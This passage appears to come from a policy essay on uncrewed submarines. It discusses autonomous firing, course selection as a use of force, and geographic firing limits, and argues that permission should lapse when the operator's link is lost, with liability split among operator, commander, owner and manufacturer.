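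Turner nevertheless favours autonomous firing. He argues that programmers can build the laws of war and the rules of engagement into the software, so that it fires only when doing so meets the legal threshold, and never out of anger or under pressure from superiors. He also thinks targeting is simpler at sea because there are fewer civilians. Removing anger and pressure would be an advantage, but the result of the legal test depends on how the software classifies the target. The crew that dragged the trawler *Karen* had mistaken it for a merchant ship. A rule against attacking civilian vessels would not protect a trawler that the software had classified as a warship.

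Even if a person makes every decision to fire, the submarine's course can affect whether force is used, and against whom. Suppose a commander permits an attack on a particular group of warships and the submarine then loses contact for two hours. At 15 knots, the ships could be anywhere within 56 kilometres of their last known position, an area of about 9,700 square kilometres. Software that searches this area chooses only a route, but any ships it finds may not be the ones the commander selected. According to Just Security, the same problem arises when a drone swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original approval still counts.

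The choice of course matters most if the submarine carries a mine, because the mine's position determines which ships will be in danger later. A navy should therefore treat choosing where to lay the mine as part of the decision to use force, even if the programme's documents describe this as navigation.

Another navy may fire on an unidentified submarine that approaches its ships or enters its territorial sea submerged, even if the software chose that course only because it was the shortest way home.

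A geographical limit on firing reduces some of these risks, but it has to allow for navigation error. If the permitted area is a square with sides of 20 kilometres and the submarine's position may be wrong by two kilometres, the submarine should fire only from an inner square with sides of 16 kilometres, which reduces the area from 400 square kilometres to 256. The target and the torpedo's path need separate limits, because a torpedo can leave the permitted area while the submarine is still inside it.

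When an armed submarine changes its destination after losing its link to its operator, its permission to fire should lapse. Even if the submarine later returns to the permitted area, it should not be allowed to fire until a person with authority has reviewed the situation and renewed the permission.

### Who answers for a course nobody chose

Software can't pay compensation or stand trial, so if a submarine chooses its own course home and tears a trawler's net, the question is which people made the decisions that led to the damage.

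| Who | What they controlled | An example of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Orders and settings before contact ended | Entered the wrong boundary for a closed area |
| Commander or master | Whether to launch, and with what permissions | Sent the vehicle out knowing that its depth gauge was suspect |
| Owner | Maintenance, training and where the vehicle is used | Used it in a fishing ground after testing it only in empty water |
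| Manufacturer | How the planner behaves and its stated limits | Sold a planner that sometimes ignored closed areas |

Existing rules place most of the responsibility on the people who run the vessel. Under the MASS Code, the master is responsible for safe operation at all times, and software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. The collision regulations do not excuse owners, masters or crews from the consequences of neglect. For a naval vehicle, the Law of the Sea Convention makes the flag state responsible for damage to a coastal state if a warship or other non-commercial government ship breaks the rules on passage.

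A person can be responsible for a vessel without being to blame for every turn it makes. It would be unfair to punish an operator for a route the software chose six hours after the link failed, if the operator had set up the software correctly and could not have intervened. The commander who allowed the software to choose is in a different position, because that was a human decision and came with a duty to ask how the software would choose routes. If the commander relied on test results that the manufacturer had misrepresented, much of the blame moves to the manufacturer.

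Liability is hardest to assign when everyone was careful and the software still chose badly. Courts generally divide the cost of a collision according to fault, so a fishing crew might have to prove negligence in a planner they can't examine. It would be fairer to make the owner of an uncrewed submarine pay for damage to others without proof of fault. The owner benefits from the voyage, can buy insurance, and can recover the money from the manufacturer if the planner was defective. Criminal blame, and a commander's responsibility for an unlawful attack, should still depend on what the person knew and did.

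All of this depends on records. The MASS Code requires ships to keep electronic data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their automated decisions. At an assumed speed of three knots, a Dive-XL would take about 28 days to cover its full range of 2,000 nautical miles. Under the 30-day minimum, the record of its first day could be erased two days after it returned. A submarine should keep the data for the whole voyage until somebody has reviewed it. Its owner should also keep on shore a signed copy of the permissions, closed areas and approved destinations it sailed with, because if the submarine is lost under an ice shelf, its log will be lost too.
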